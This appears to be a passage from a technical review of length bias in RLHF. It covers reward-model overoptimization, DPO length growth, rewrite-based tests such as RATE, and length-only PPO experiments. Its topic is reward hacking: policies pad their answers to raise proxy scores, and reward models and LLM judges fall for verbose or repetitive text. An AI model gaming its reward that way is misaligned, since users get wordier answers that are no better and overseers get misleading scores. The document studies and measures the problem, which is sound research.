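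PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, also learns from its current policy, but that does little to prevent padding. The second algorithm could learn that the button was useless because its reward depended on the actual weather. In RLHF the reward is the reward model's score, which corresponds to the barometer reading, and padding raises it every time.

The common-cause account also implies that length bias can change direction, depending on what makes answers long in the training data. If mathematical solutions are often long because the writer got lost, a reward model should learn to give longer solutions lower scores. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that ordinary reward models gave markedly lower scores to longer answers in mathematics. This may instead be because harder problems need longer solutions and get lower scores. But if the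 reward models do penalize length itself, a policy could raise its score by leaving out steps, without making its answers more correct.

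## The view that training pushes answers past the lengths raters saw

Suppose raters compare answers of 50 to 300 words and usually prefer the longer one. A reward model fitted to their choices will score longer answers higher, and the data don't show at what length this should stop. If training then stretches the policy's typical answer to 900 words, the reward model is scoring answers much longer than any the raters saw. According to the extremal explanation, most of the harm from length bias occurs at these unrated lengths.

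If the reward model's score keeps rising with length, training for high scores moves the policy towards the longest answers, which have the fewest labels and so the least evidence behind their scores. This can happen even if the raters were careful and the reward model is right about the answers it was fitted to.

### Two forms of extremal failure

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms of extremal Goodhart. In one, "model insufficiency", the same relation between proxy and goal holds everywhere, but the fitted version is too simple. For example, each extra sentence of an answer may add slightly less value than the one before. A straight line might closely match the true curve between 50 and 300 words but could be far too high at 900 words.

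In a "change in regime", the relation between two quantities itself changes past some threshold. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is wind speed, which depends on height differently above the atmospheric boundary layer, so even perfect measurements from below it would mislead us about wind speeds above it. The same would happen with answer length if people read every word of the first screenful and skimmed the rest, or if a model ran out of facts and began to repeat itself.

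A more flexible reward model, or more labels at the same lengths, can reduce the error when the fit is too simple. When the error comes from a change in regime, only labels for answers beyond the threshold help.

### A length limit in the toy model

The toy model needs one change to show this failure. Length is still content plus padding, L = c + p, but quality is now

V = c − max(0, L − 3).

Length doesn't reduce an answer's value to the reader until the answer is 300 tokens longer than average. Beyond that, every further 100 tokens reduces the value by as much as 100 tokens of content adds.

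Length has a variance of 2, so L = 3 is about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, and only about 1.7% of rated answers are longer. These answers lower the fitted slope only from 0.5 to 0.48, so R = 0.5L is still a good approximation.

Now consider an answer with L = 6. Content and padding vary equally, so a typical answer of this length has c = 3 and p = 3. Then

R = 0.5 × 6 = 3, V = 3 − (6 − 3) = 0.

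The answer gets a very high score but is no better than an average one. More generally, expected quality at length L is L/2 up to L = 3 and 3 − L/2 beyond it. Quality peaks at 1.5 when L = 3, falls back to 0 at L = 6 and is negative after that, while the score keeps rising.

Half of the extra length is real content, as in ordinary answers, so selection alone can cause this failure without deliberate padding. If best-of-n keeps the longest answer, expected quality peaks at about 1.2 around n = 50 and falls to 0.7 at n = 1,000. Without the length limit, it was 2.3 at n = 1,000 and still rising.

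New labels on the policy's own answers also help more here than they did against uniform padding, which left the slope unchanged. If raters compared pairs of answers with lengths around L = 6 in this version of the model, the shorter answer would win about 75% of the time and the refitted slope would be −0.5, so the new labels would correct the reward model.

### The gold-score curves

Gao and colleagues produced the best-known evidence that optimization can go too far. In place of human raters, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers, with the higher-scoring answer in each pair marked as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimized a policy against each proxy, and tracked the gold score of the resulting answers. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score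 kept rising.

They measured the distance from the starting policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and fitted one curve to each method:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. The α term represents improvement, and the β term a loss that grows with distance. Both constants depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement learning curve at d = exp(α/β − 1).

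Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several, not by deriving them from theory, and the reinforcement learning curve can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. However, they chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, largely by elimination. Under their assumptions, regressional failure, which they connect to α, can't make the gold score fall, and they expected causal failure to look much like regressional failure. The remaining possibility is that optimization moves the policy's answers away from those the proxy was trained on, and they think this accounts for most of β. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, which they interpret as greater robustness.

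Their formula also agrees with the toy model about fresh labels. If developers split training into k equal stages and retrain the proxy between them, the final gold score increases by βd log k, assuming α and β stay the same.

The best-of-n results strengthen the case against a causal explanation. Best-of-n only selects among sampled answers, so the fall seen with it can't be causal Goodhart on the narrower definition.

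But a fall alone doesn't show that the answers had left the range of the training data. Heavy-tailed errors in the proxy can also leave a high-scoring policy no better than the starting model, although the reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured looked light-tailed. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports curves like those of Gao and colleagues in small simulated environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization of a proxy increased. Each proxy was a blend of the true reward and a second, random one, so gaps in training data could not have caused the fall.

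A more basic limitation for length bias is that Gao and colleagues measured the overall score, not length. Their curves would look the same if the policy had learned to flatter the reader or use odd phrases that the proxy happened to score highly.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* examines how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. It combines a theoretical model with experiments that use a 70-billion-parameter gold model. In both, the achievable gain grows roughly as

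√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Going further is useful only while K is below about log M, so doubling the useful divergence requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons. The theory assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others, so labels provide no information about an answer that appears in no comparison. Real reward models do generalize to unseen answers, which makes them useful but also allows them to extend a preference for length too far.

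### Length under direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference data without a separate reward model. It starts from the exact solution to the KL-penalized problem, in which the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. (This β is the strength of the KL penalty, not the constant in Gao and colleagues' curves.) Turning the equation around gives the reward in terms of the policy:

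r = β log(π(answer) / π₀(answer)) + a constant for the prompt,

where π is the policy and π₀ is the starting model. The constant cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt, so the Bradley-Terry loss becomes

−log σ(β log[π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)]).

Minimizing this loss raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. The quantity β log(π/π₀) is called the implicit reward. Standard DPO trains only on a fixed set of pairs and never scores the policy's new answers, so one might expect the lengths of those answers to stay close to the lengths in the data.

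*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on Anthropic's "helpful and harmless" dialogues and on TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts. The chosen answers were only 5% to 8% longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the dialogues and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long on average.

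Park and colleagues blame out-of-distribution behaviour, meaning behaviour on answers unlike those in the training data. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's own answers, but length explained 30% to 46% of the reward's variance on answers written by the trained policies.

The summaries went further beyond the lengths in the data than the dialogue answers did. Dialogue answer lengths had a standard deviation of about 74 tokens, so a 160-token answer was about one standard deviation above the mean, and raters would have seen many that long. Summary lengths had a standard deviation of about 14 tokens, so a 76-token summary was nearly three standard deviations above the mean. The extremal explanation is therefore more plausible for the summaries.

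The correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because longer answers would tend to have higher implicit rewards even if training had created no preference for length. The implicit reward is a sum with one term per token, and when a policy scores its own samples, each term is positive on average because the policy writes more of the tokens that training has made more probable. The same caution applies to *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), which used the implicit reward to choose between a policy's new answers. The chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones, although UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, is almost balanced in length. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) argues that the DPO objective itself depends on length, apart from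 any bias in the data.

### What the length term changed

Park and colleagues then subtracted a cost for each token from the reward. In the loss, this adds

α × (length of chosen − length of rejected)

inside σ, where α is the cost per token. When the chosen answer is longer, this term already accounts for part of the preference, so the policy learns less from the pair. When the chosen answer is shorter, the policy learns more.

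The policies trained with the length term wrote answers much closer in length to those of the model before DPO. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with the chosen answers in the data. At the same KL penalty, the new policies' win rates were slightly higher than those of standard DPO on dialogues and slightly lower on summaries, but neither difference was statistically significant. At similar lengths, their win rates were close to 20% better on dialogues and 15% better on summaries. Much of the extra length had apparently added little, since the longer answers did not win significantly more often even though GPT-4 tends to favour them.

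With ordinary DPO, the win rate on dialogues peaked within the first tenth of the first pass through the data, when answers were already almost twice as long as before training. Answers then kept growing, but the win rate did not improve further. This plateau looks more like padding than like the toy model's length limit, under which quality should fall. But if the judge favours longer answers, the win rate could stay flat even as quality falls.

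The length term did not fully solve the problem. On the policies' own answers, the implicit reward still correlated with length.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues followed up in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), testing DPO and two related methods on the summaries with models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted the results well, although a simple quadratic in d fitted them about as well. Adding the length term did not prevent the fall and may have made it worse, which suggests that length was not the only feature being over-optimized.

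Rafailov and colleagues also give a small example of how preference data can leave unseen answers unconstrained. Suppose there are three answers, A, B and C, and raters preferred A to B once and B to A once. A policy that gives A and B equal probability minimizes the DPO loss, but so does a policy that always gives C, which nobody rated.

One finding from Rafailov and colleagues fits the extremal explanation less well. Length explained more of the implicit reward in the smallest model and in models that had stayed closer to their starting point. If the problem came only from moving too far from that point, length should have explained less in the models that stayed close. They suggest that a policy relies more on simple features such as length when it has limited capacity or is kept close to its starting point.

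### Testing reward models on new answers

Developers usually test a reward model on a fixed set of answers, which *Reward Bias Substitution* calls the audit distribution. But training depends on how the reward model scores the answers the policy comes to write (the policy-induced distribution). The paper proves that a correction for a bias such as length can help when training starts from one model and do harm when it starts from another, even if its results on the audit distribution are identical in both cases.

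*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a similar gap in experiments with language models trained to judge pairs of stories. Some judges wrote out their reasoning first, and others answered at once. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a gold model on a fixed set of human-written stories. But policies trained with the judges that answered at once reached the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. With one reasoning judge, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 Elo points and then fell to 501. The gold model also learned from votes on human-written stories, so its ratings of the policies' stories may be unreliable too. The study does not isolate the effect of length.

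Huang, He and colleagues (2026) tested length more directly in *Long-form RewardBench*. They generated answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and made two copies of each, inserting false or harmful statements into one and accurate or harmless counterparts at the same places in the other. GPT-4o, used as a judge, generally became worse at picking the better copy as the answers grew longer. A conventional reward model, which outputs a single score, was much less affected by length, though it detected errors more reliably near the end of an answer.

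In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues divided 30,000 preference pairs into four groups by length and trained reward models on each group. Conventional reward models had about the same accuracy on the benchmark whichever group they were trained on. Models that wrote out their judgements generally did better after training on longer answers.

This is encouraging about ranking, but it doesn't settle whether reward models extend a preference for length too far. The two copies in the error test were about equally long, so any bonus for length would cancel. In the main benchmark, the better answers were also longer on average (3,208 tokens against 2,741), so a reward model that favoured length too strongly could still score well. A more direct test would be to extend answers well past the lengths in a reward model's training data and check whether the model's scores kept rising after readers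 stopped preferring the longer version.

The extremal explanation also holds only if training makes answers much longer, which it doesn't always do. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model against a reward model on several mixtures of prompts. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the untrained model's answers averaged 668 tokens. Training on chat prompts raised this by 9%, to 729, and training on mathematics prompts lowered it to 400.

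## Whether reward models pay for length itself

Under the causal explanation, a reward model should score an answer higher if someone makes it longer and changes nothing else. If length matters only as a sign of quality, and the reward model can recognise quality in the text, the score should barely change. Researchers have to edit answers to test this, but almost any edit that changes an answer's length also changes something else.

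### Comparing answers as they come

The easiest method sorts existing answers into long and short ones and subtracts the average scores:

naive difference = E[R | long] − E[R | short].

Like Shen and colleagues' plot of scored answers, this can't isolate the effect of length, because long answers may also be more helpful, better laid out or written in reply to different questions. Conversely, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) point out in *RATE* that a reward model that scored only length would seem to reward helpfulness if helpful answers tend to be long.

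To learn about padding, we need the difference between two versions of the same answer:

effect of length = E[R(longer version) − R(shorter version)].

Only one version of each answer exists, so Reber and colleagues had a language model write the other.

### Why one rewrite isn't enough

When GPT-4o lengthens or shortens an answer, it also corrects typos, tidies the layout and makes the tone slightly more formal. In one film review, it removed stray HTML tags while shortening the text. A reward model may react to any of these changes, so comparing an original with its rewrite doesn't separate the effect of length from that of GPT-4o's style.

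One of Reber and colleagues' examples shows how much this can matter. The original text, from a collection of Reddit answers to everyday questions called ELI5, explains in about 70 words why shaking your limbs after a stretch feels good. ArmoRM, an open reward model, gave it 0.113. GPT-4o expanded it to about 120 words without adding facts, and this version scored 0.127. GPT-4o then shortened its own version to 56 words, and the result scored 0.138. Comparing the original with the longer version suggests that the added length raised the score, but the shorter of GPT-4o's two versions scored higher.

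RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) uses only that second comparison. It works as follows:

1. Label each answer as long or short, using a length threshold.
2. Ask GPT-4o to rewrite a short answer to be longer, or a long one to be shorter, and to "change *nothing* else".
3. Ask GPT-4o to rewrite the result back in the other direction.
4. Score both rewrites, subtract the score of the shorter from that of the longer, and ignore the original's score.
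5. Average these differences over all the answers.

To see why this helps, let τ be the effect of length on the score and e the average effect of GPT-4o's style. If the original is short, a single rewrite gives the longer version the new style, and the measured difference is τ + e. If the original is long, the shorter version gets the new style, and the difference is τ − e. With two rewrites, both versions have it:

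(τ + e) − e = τ.

Reber and colleagues prove that the average is then an unbiased estimate of the effect of length under two main assumptions. The rewriter's incidental changes must add to the score separately from length and content, and must follow the same distribution in every rewrite.

They also tested the method on a classifier that scores film reviews by how positive they are, so length should almost certainly not affect its scores. They drew samples of about 9,000 reviews. In the first sample, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long. In the last, all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones short. As the imbalance grew, the naive method showed a large effect of length, although the classifier had not changed. RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

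The second assumption is less secure for reward models in general. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), GPT-5-mini graded language-model rewrites from 1 to 10. Rewrites that added a feature averaged 9.38, while those that removed one averaged 7.97, and a second judge also gave lower grades to removals. Every RATE pair contains one rewrite that lengthened a text and one that shortened it, so errors that occur in only one direction would not cancel. However, these grades don't show how much such errors would change a reward.

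Shortening an answer can also remove facts that lengthening can't restore. If GPT-4o cuts a long answer and then expands the result, RATE compares a short answer with a wordier copy of it. That is a good test of padding, but it doesn't measure the value of the original answer's extra length.

### What RATE found

Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen ELI5 answers, four originally short and four originally long, with their rewrites and ArmoRM scores. The table gives the longer version's average score advantage under each method.

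| Method | Originally short | Originally long | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive (long originals minus short originals) | – | – | 0.014 |
| Single rewrite | 0.029 | 0.009 | 0.019 |
| Double rewrite (RATE) | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.002 |

For scale, the original answers scored between 0.079 and 0.140. The longer version scored higher in all eight cases with single rewrites and in five with double rewrites. Eight answers are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the two methods also gave substantially different results on the full ELI5 data.

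The gap between the single-rewrite rows fits the explanation above. GPT-4o's style inflates the apparent effect of length when the original is short and reduces it when the original is long.

Reber and colleagues compared naive and RATE estimates for three reward models that ranked near the top of a standard benchmark in 2024. For FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, the naive method overstated the effect of length, though some effect remained under RATE. NCSOFT trained another of the models to counter several suspected biases in FsfairX. Under RATE, its length bias had gone, but it now penalised complex writing. ArmoRM had little length bias and did not penalise complexity. Reber and colleagues conclude that earlier work may have overreported FsfairX's length bias because of non-causal correlations.

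This is good evidence that naive comparisons can exaggerate length bias, but the rest of the correlation doesn't necessarily reflect quality. Long answers may score well because of their layout or tone, and RATE would remove that part of the correlation too. An estimate near zero is also an average over one rewriter's edits, with length reduced to two categories, so some kinds of padding could still raise scores a lot while others lower them by as much.

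### Longer versions that people liked less

RATE measures what a reward model favours, but without human ratings it can't show whether the model is wrong to favour it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used the same double rewriting and added human judges. GPT-4o answered 100 single-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbots' answers. It then lengthened each answer and shortened the longer version again. The reward models and the human judges compared these two rewrites.

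On average, four open reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs. Three people judged each pair, and the majority preferred the longer version in only 33.7%.

Three language models used as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also differed from the human majority. Of the five features Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, length and vagueness produced the largest disagreements for these judges. For the reward models, vagueness and jargon produced the largest disagreements, but the disagreement on length was still substantial.

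The 26-point gap between reward models and people is so large that sampling error is unlikely to explain it. The 60.1% figure is less certain, because it comes from about 100 questions and the four reward models were trained on the same preference data, so they probably make similar mistakes.

The human figure of 33.7% would correspond to a preference for the longer version in 30 of the 89 length pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues had left after removing ties and three-way splits. Their agreement rate implies that only about one in six of the 89 verdicts was unanimous, which is no more than random choices would produce. People therefore leaned towards the shorter version overall but were rarely unanimous about a particular pair.

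The longer answers probably also differ in more than length. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' sample pair, the short answer says that regular exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer one adds jogging, cycling, a figure of 30 minutes a day and a mention of cortisol, in much stiffer language. A reader might dislike phrases such as "muscular fortification" without minding the length, and a reward model might reward the added details. The comparison therefore shows that reward models and people react differently to GPT-4o's way of lengthening text, but it doesn't establish that they react differently to length itself.

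Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 training pairs to see whether the reward models' preference for longer answers came from the training labels. The correlation between length and human choices was about the same in these pairs as in the rewritten pairs, where people leaned towards shorter answers. The labels therefore don't seem to have favoured length directly. The reward models may instead have learned the preference through a feature that often accompanies length, such as lists. When only one of two answers in the training data used a list, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time.

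### Repetition and verbosity

An older test, the "repetitive list" attack from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), controls the added text more tightly. It uses 23 answers that contain a numbered list. GPT-4 rephrases each list without adding information, and the rephrased copy goes before the original list. A language model judge fails if it rates the repetitive answer above the original answer.

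All the judges in that study were vulnerable, but GPT-4 was much less so than the others. The judges correctly declared a tie when given two identical answers, so their failures were not simply random picks. However, these judges were language models comparing two answers at once, and a reward model that scores answers one at a time could behave differently.

More recent judges also differ from one another. In *Judging the Judges*, three favoured padded answers, with scores of 0.24 to 0.44 on a scale where zero means no preference. Claude slightly disfavoured them, at −0.12, and GPT-4o was close to neutral, at −0.04. Both still chose complete answers over truncated ones, so they weren't just ignoring length or favouring brevity.

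For reward models, the closest equivalent is in *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses grade-school mathematics problems, where an answer can get longer without becoming more or less correct. For each problem, the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote a correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one of similar length (184 words) and a verbose rewrite of the correct one (477 words).

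Fein and colleagues then measured how often each of five reward models scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, first with the concise version and then with the verbose one. If verbosity has no effect, the two rates should match. They differed for every model, but not always in the same direction.

An older reward model built on DeBERTa, a text encoder that predates chat assistants, performed at chance when the correct solution was concise but usually chose the correct solution when it was verbose. It apparently couldn't tell right from wrong and relied on length. Several newer models did worse when the correct solution was verbose, sometimes scoring a concise wrong answer above it. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected.

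The penalty may have other causes. An 8-billion-parameter model may add mistakes or confusion when it expands a solution to almost three times its length, in which case the longer solution deserves a lower score. The comparison also uses a single rewrite, so the penalty could partly reflect a change in style. That change should be smaller than when GPT-4o rewrites a Reddit post, because Llama also wrote the original solution.

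Fein and colleagues compared answers to the same problem, so the difficulty of the problems can't explain the lower scores here, as it could in the earlier results for mathematics.

They also give an example of a naive correlation with the wrong sign. On RewardBench 2, a standard test set for reward models, the rank correlation between score and length was 0.611 for the DeBERTa model and 0.267 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models that overcorrected. Lengthening a correct solution made it less likely to win under the Skywork model, even though the positive correlation alone would suggest that the model favours long answers.

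Part of the reason may be that RewardBench 2 pools answers to many different prompts. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to the same prompt, the correlations averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across the five models. This figure is more relevant to training, where a policy controls the length of its answers but not the prompts.

*Reward Bias Substitution* cites Fein and colleagues among its evidence that reward models' scores still depend on length, independently of content. The scores do depend on length, but several recent models score longer answers lower when content is held fixed.

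### Whether the results conflict

RATE found little effect of length in two of its three reward models, while the four models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* favoured the longer version in 60% of pairs. These results differ partly because RATE reports the average difference in score, and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* reports how often the longer version wins. The longer version can win most pairs and still have almost no average advantage if its wins are smaller than its losses. In the eight ELI5 examples, it won five times (62.5%) but scored only 0.002 higher on average. Both studies could therefore be describing a similar, fairly weak preference.

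The starting texts also differ. ELI5's answers are informal ones by Reddit users, whereas GPT-4o wrote all the answers in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, with instructions to be as helpful as possible. GPT-4o's answers probably cover the main points already, so extra words are more likely to be filler. This would help explain why people preferred the shorter versions.

The mathematics results look harder to reconcile, since Bharadwaj and colleagues and Fein and colleagues both tested Skywork reward models, including versions built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The reward models in the earlier study came from 2024 and favoured longer text, while those in the later study used a newer training pipeline and penalised it. That suggests a real change between generations, but the tasks also changed, and open-ended questions leave much more room for useful elaboration than solved arithmetic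 problems do. Running both generations on the same pairs would show how much each difference matters, but none of these studies did so.

RATE found no remaining length bias in the NCSOFT model, which was trained on the OffsetBias dataset. The earlier Skywork models were also trained on OffsetBias, but they still favoured longer versions. OffsetBias was only one part of their large training collection, so the other data may have outweighed it.

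The experiments also lengthen answers in different ways. The repetitive list adds words but no information, the mathematics test adds explanation to an already correct solution, and the GPT-4o rewrites add a mixture of wording, detail and jargon. Fein and colleagues cite work by Hu and colleagues that separates an answer's desirability from the amount of information it contains. A similar separation would make these results easier to compare. Kim, Oh and Lee, in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, build pairs that isolate content from verbosity, though they use them to train reward models.

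### A sign of quality that a policy can fake

RATE's small estimates support the regressional view, because they suggest that much of the correlation between score and length comes from other things long answers contain. A small positive effect still fits that view, since a reward model that measures content imperfectly should give length a little weight, as in the toy model.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, reward models tended to give higher scores to answers that had been deliberately lengthened, while people tended to like those answers less. The causal view predicts this pattern. At least part of the problem is therefore a mismatch between the reward models and human preferences.

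The regressional view can explain why a reward model learns to use length, and the causal view can explain why a policy then gains by padding. At least in the toy model, where greater length is always evidence of more content, neither view predicts the negative effect in the newer models.

Even if lengthening answers had an average effect near zero on their scores, a policy could still exploit the reward model by padding. GPT-4o was told to lengthen answers without being told how ArmoRM would score them, and the score changes in the eight ELI5 examples ranged from -0.009 to +0.010. A policy in training does get the scores, so it can repeat the additions that raise them and drop the rest.

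## How much of the reward gained in training comes from length

Tests on rewritten answers show what a reward model favours, but not how much a policy will rely on it. Measuring that requires training a policy and comparing its answers before and after. Singhal and colleagues did this in 2023 with Llama-7B, an early open language model, and WebGPT, Stack and RLCD, the same three preference datasets on which they had tested the rule of always picking the longer answer.

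"A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF" fitted a reward model to each of three datasets and used PPO to train a policy against it. During PPO training, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

Some of the longer answers were also better. When asked which mixture a strong magnet would separate, the WebGPT policy chose paper cups and plastic cups before training. After training, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then discussed the other options for several sentences. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, it wrote one sentence before training and seven afterwards, including advice on medication for people who move a lot in their sleep.

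### Reward at equal length

To separate the effect of length from everything else, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers by length into 20-token bands. Within each band, they subtracted the average reward before training from the average reward after it. They call the mean of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each band, the non-length reward gain.

| Dataset | Total reward gain | Non-length gain | Share |
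|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

By this measure, nearly all of the gain on WebGPT and about three-quarters of the gain on RLCD came from longer answers. The share was lower on Stack, perhaps partly because answers there were already close to the cap of about 256 tokens and had little room to grow.

The 2% figure is unreliable because few WebGPT answers from before and after training fell in the same length bands. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the training with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept WebGPT answers to 120 tokens on average. The non-length share on WebGPT rose to 15%, but the total gain was much smaller (0.20). The non-length share fell to 19% on RLCD and barely changed on Stack.

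Each length band also mixes answers to different prompts. If training lengthens most answers, a 100-token answer written after training probably replies to a simpler question than a 100-token answer written before it. Bradley-Terry training compares only answers to the same prompt, so scores for different prompts may not be comparable. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a correction that avoids this problem. The correction rescales each answer's reward and length using the starting model's answers to the same prompt, then fits a straight line and subtracts the part of the reward that length predicts. This also subtracts any reward for real quality that rises with length.

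Even when length accounts for most of the reward gain, the longer answers may still be better. In the toy model, the score depends only on length, so the non-length gain would be zero whether training had added content or padding.

### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|.

The reward is highest when an answer matches the target length and falls steadily on either side. The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD.

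The comparison also includes a baseline that needs no further training, which is to draw eight answers from the starting model and keep the longest. AlpacaFarm, a system that uses OpenAI models to imitate human annotators, compared each method's answers with ordinary answers from the starting model on 500 prompts per dataset. The table gives the win rates, with average length in tokens in brackets.

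| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only PPO | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only PPO, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of 8 samples | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

Training on length alone worked about as well as training on a learned reward model. With 500 prompts, sampling error is about 2 percentage points, so the small differences between the two methods could easily be chance.

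Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated judges may favour length too. This could explain part of both methods' advantage over the starting model. But on WebGPT, ordinary PPO's answers were almost twice as long as those from length-only PPO, with nearly the same win rate. The extra 112 tokens therefore seem to have done little to improve the win rate, even with judges that may favour length.

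### Longest-of-8 as a sampling test

These results can be used for a version of Garrabrant's test for causal Goodhart. The longest of eight samples is the sampled answer, and length-only training is the intervention. If training had taught the policy only to pad, its answers should have been worse than sampled answers of the same length.

The length-only policy did better than the longest samples on WebGPT and RLCD. On WebGPT, it won 56% of comparisons with 118-token answers, while the longest samples won 48% with 141 tokens. On RLCD, it won 64% with 98 tokens, while the longest samples won 52% with 117. A judge's preference for length can't explain these differences, because the more successful answers were shorter. On Stack, the two methods produced similar lengths and win rates.

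The regressional view also fits the results poorly here. It predicts that the longest of eight samples should usually beat an ordinary one. We can estimate how often by applying the same normal-distribution formula as before to the longer answer's win rate in the preference data. If length influenced the judges as much as it influenced the preference labels, the longest sample would win about 57% of the time on WebGPT, 62% on Stack and 66% on RLCD. The actual rates were 48%, 57% and 52%.

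One possible reason is that the preference data compare answers that differ in many ways, while the eight samples all come from one small model. That model's longest answer may be the most rambling one. Length would then be a worse sign of quality among the policy's own samples than among the answers used to train the reward model.

It is less clear why length-only training improved the answers. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty helped. Repetitive text would be very improbable under the starting model and so incur a large penalty, while more descriptive writing could reach the target length with a smaller one. The runs without a penalty support this, since their answers were longer but look much more like padding, winning only 53% of comparisons on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

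But a KL penalty alone shouldn't make training beat sampling by this much. In theory, best-of-n comes close to the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective, so the two methods should give similar answers at similar lengths. PPO may also have made the policy's writing less erratic, which would help a weak model whatever the reward. Training the same policy on a reward unrelated to length or quality would test this.

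### Balancing the preference data

Singhal and colleagues also tried to find out which part of the process was responsible. They tested changes to PPO such as strengthening the KL penalty, dropping long answers from training, and subtracting a length penalty from the reward. The answers were often shorter than with ordinary PPO but usually still longer than the starting model's, and the reward always ended lower. In several runs the reward didn't rise at all, so the policy apparently had trouble raising its score by means other than length.

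They had more success with the preference data. They balanced a dataset by discarding pairs until, for any given difference in length, the preferred answer was the longer one as often as the shorter one.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Length correlation before | Length correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 52.6% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack | 70% | 61.9% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
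| RLCD | 80% | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Here accuracy means how often the reward model agreed with held-out labels, and the correlation is between length and reward among eight answers to the same prompt.

On WebGPT, balancing reduced the reward model's accuracy almost to chance, so the model seems to have learned little from that dataset beyond length and whatever correlates with it. Lack of data probably doesn't explain the drop. The longer answer had won only slightly more than half of the original pairs, so balancing may have discarded as little as a ninth of them.

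The best result was on Stack, where the policy trained with the balanced reward model produced answers averaging 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the starting model, and beat ordinary PPO in 57% of comparisons. The balanced reward model had evidently learned something useful besides length.

On RLCD, balancing barely changed the correlation, even though length no longer predicted the label. Balancing removes only the overall link between length and preference, so the reward model could still favour features that make answers longer, such as lists or extra detail. The policy's answers still grew to 82 tokens, and it won only 44% of comparisons with ordinary PPO.

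When training the reward models, adding data worked better than discarding it. Singhal and colleagues added pairs that ranked an answer to the right question, even one that raters had rejected, above an answer to a different question. This roughly halved the correlation between reward and length on WebGPT and reduced it by about a third on the other two datasets, without lowering accuracy. Whether an answer is on topic has little to do with its length, so these pairs gave the reward model something other than length to learn.

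### Confident predictions follow length

To see how the bias arises, Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for five passes through the data and recorded how far each preferred answer outscored its rival. For most pairs, the average gap stayed close to zero. When the reward model was confident, it usually gave the longer answer the higher score, both in pairs it got right and in pairs it got wrong.

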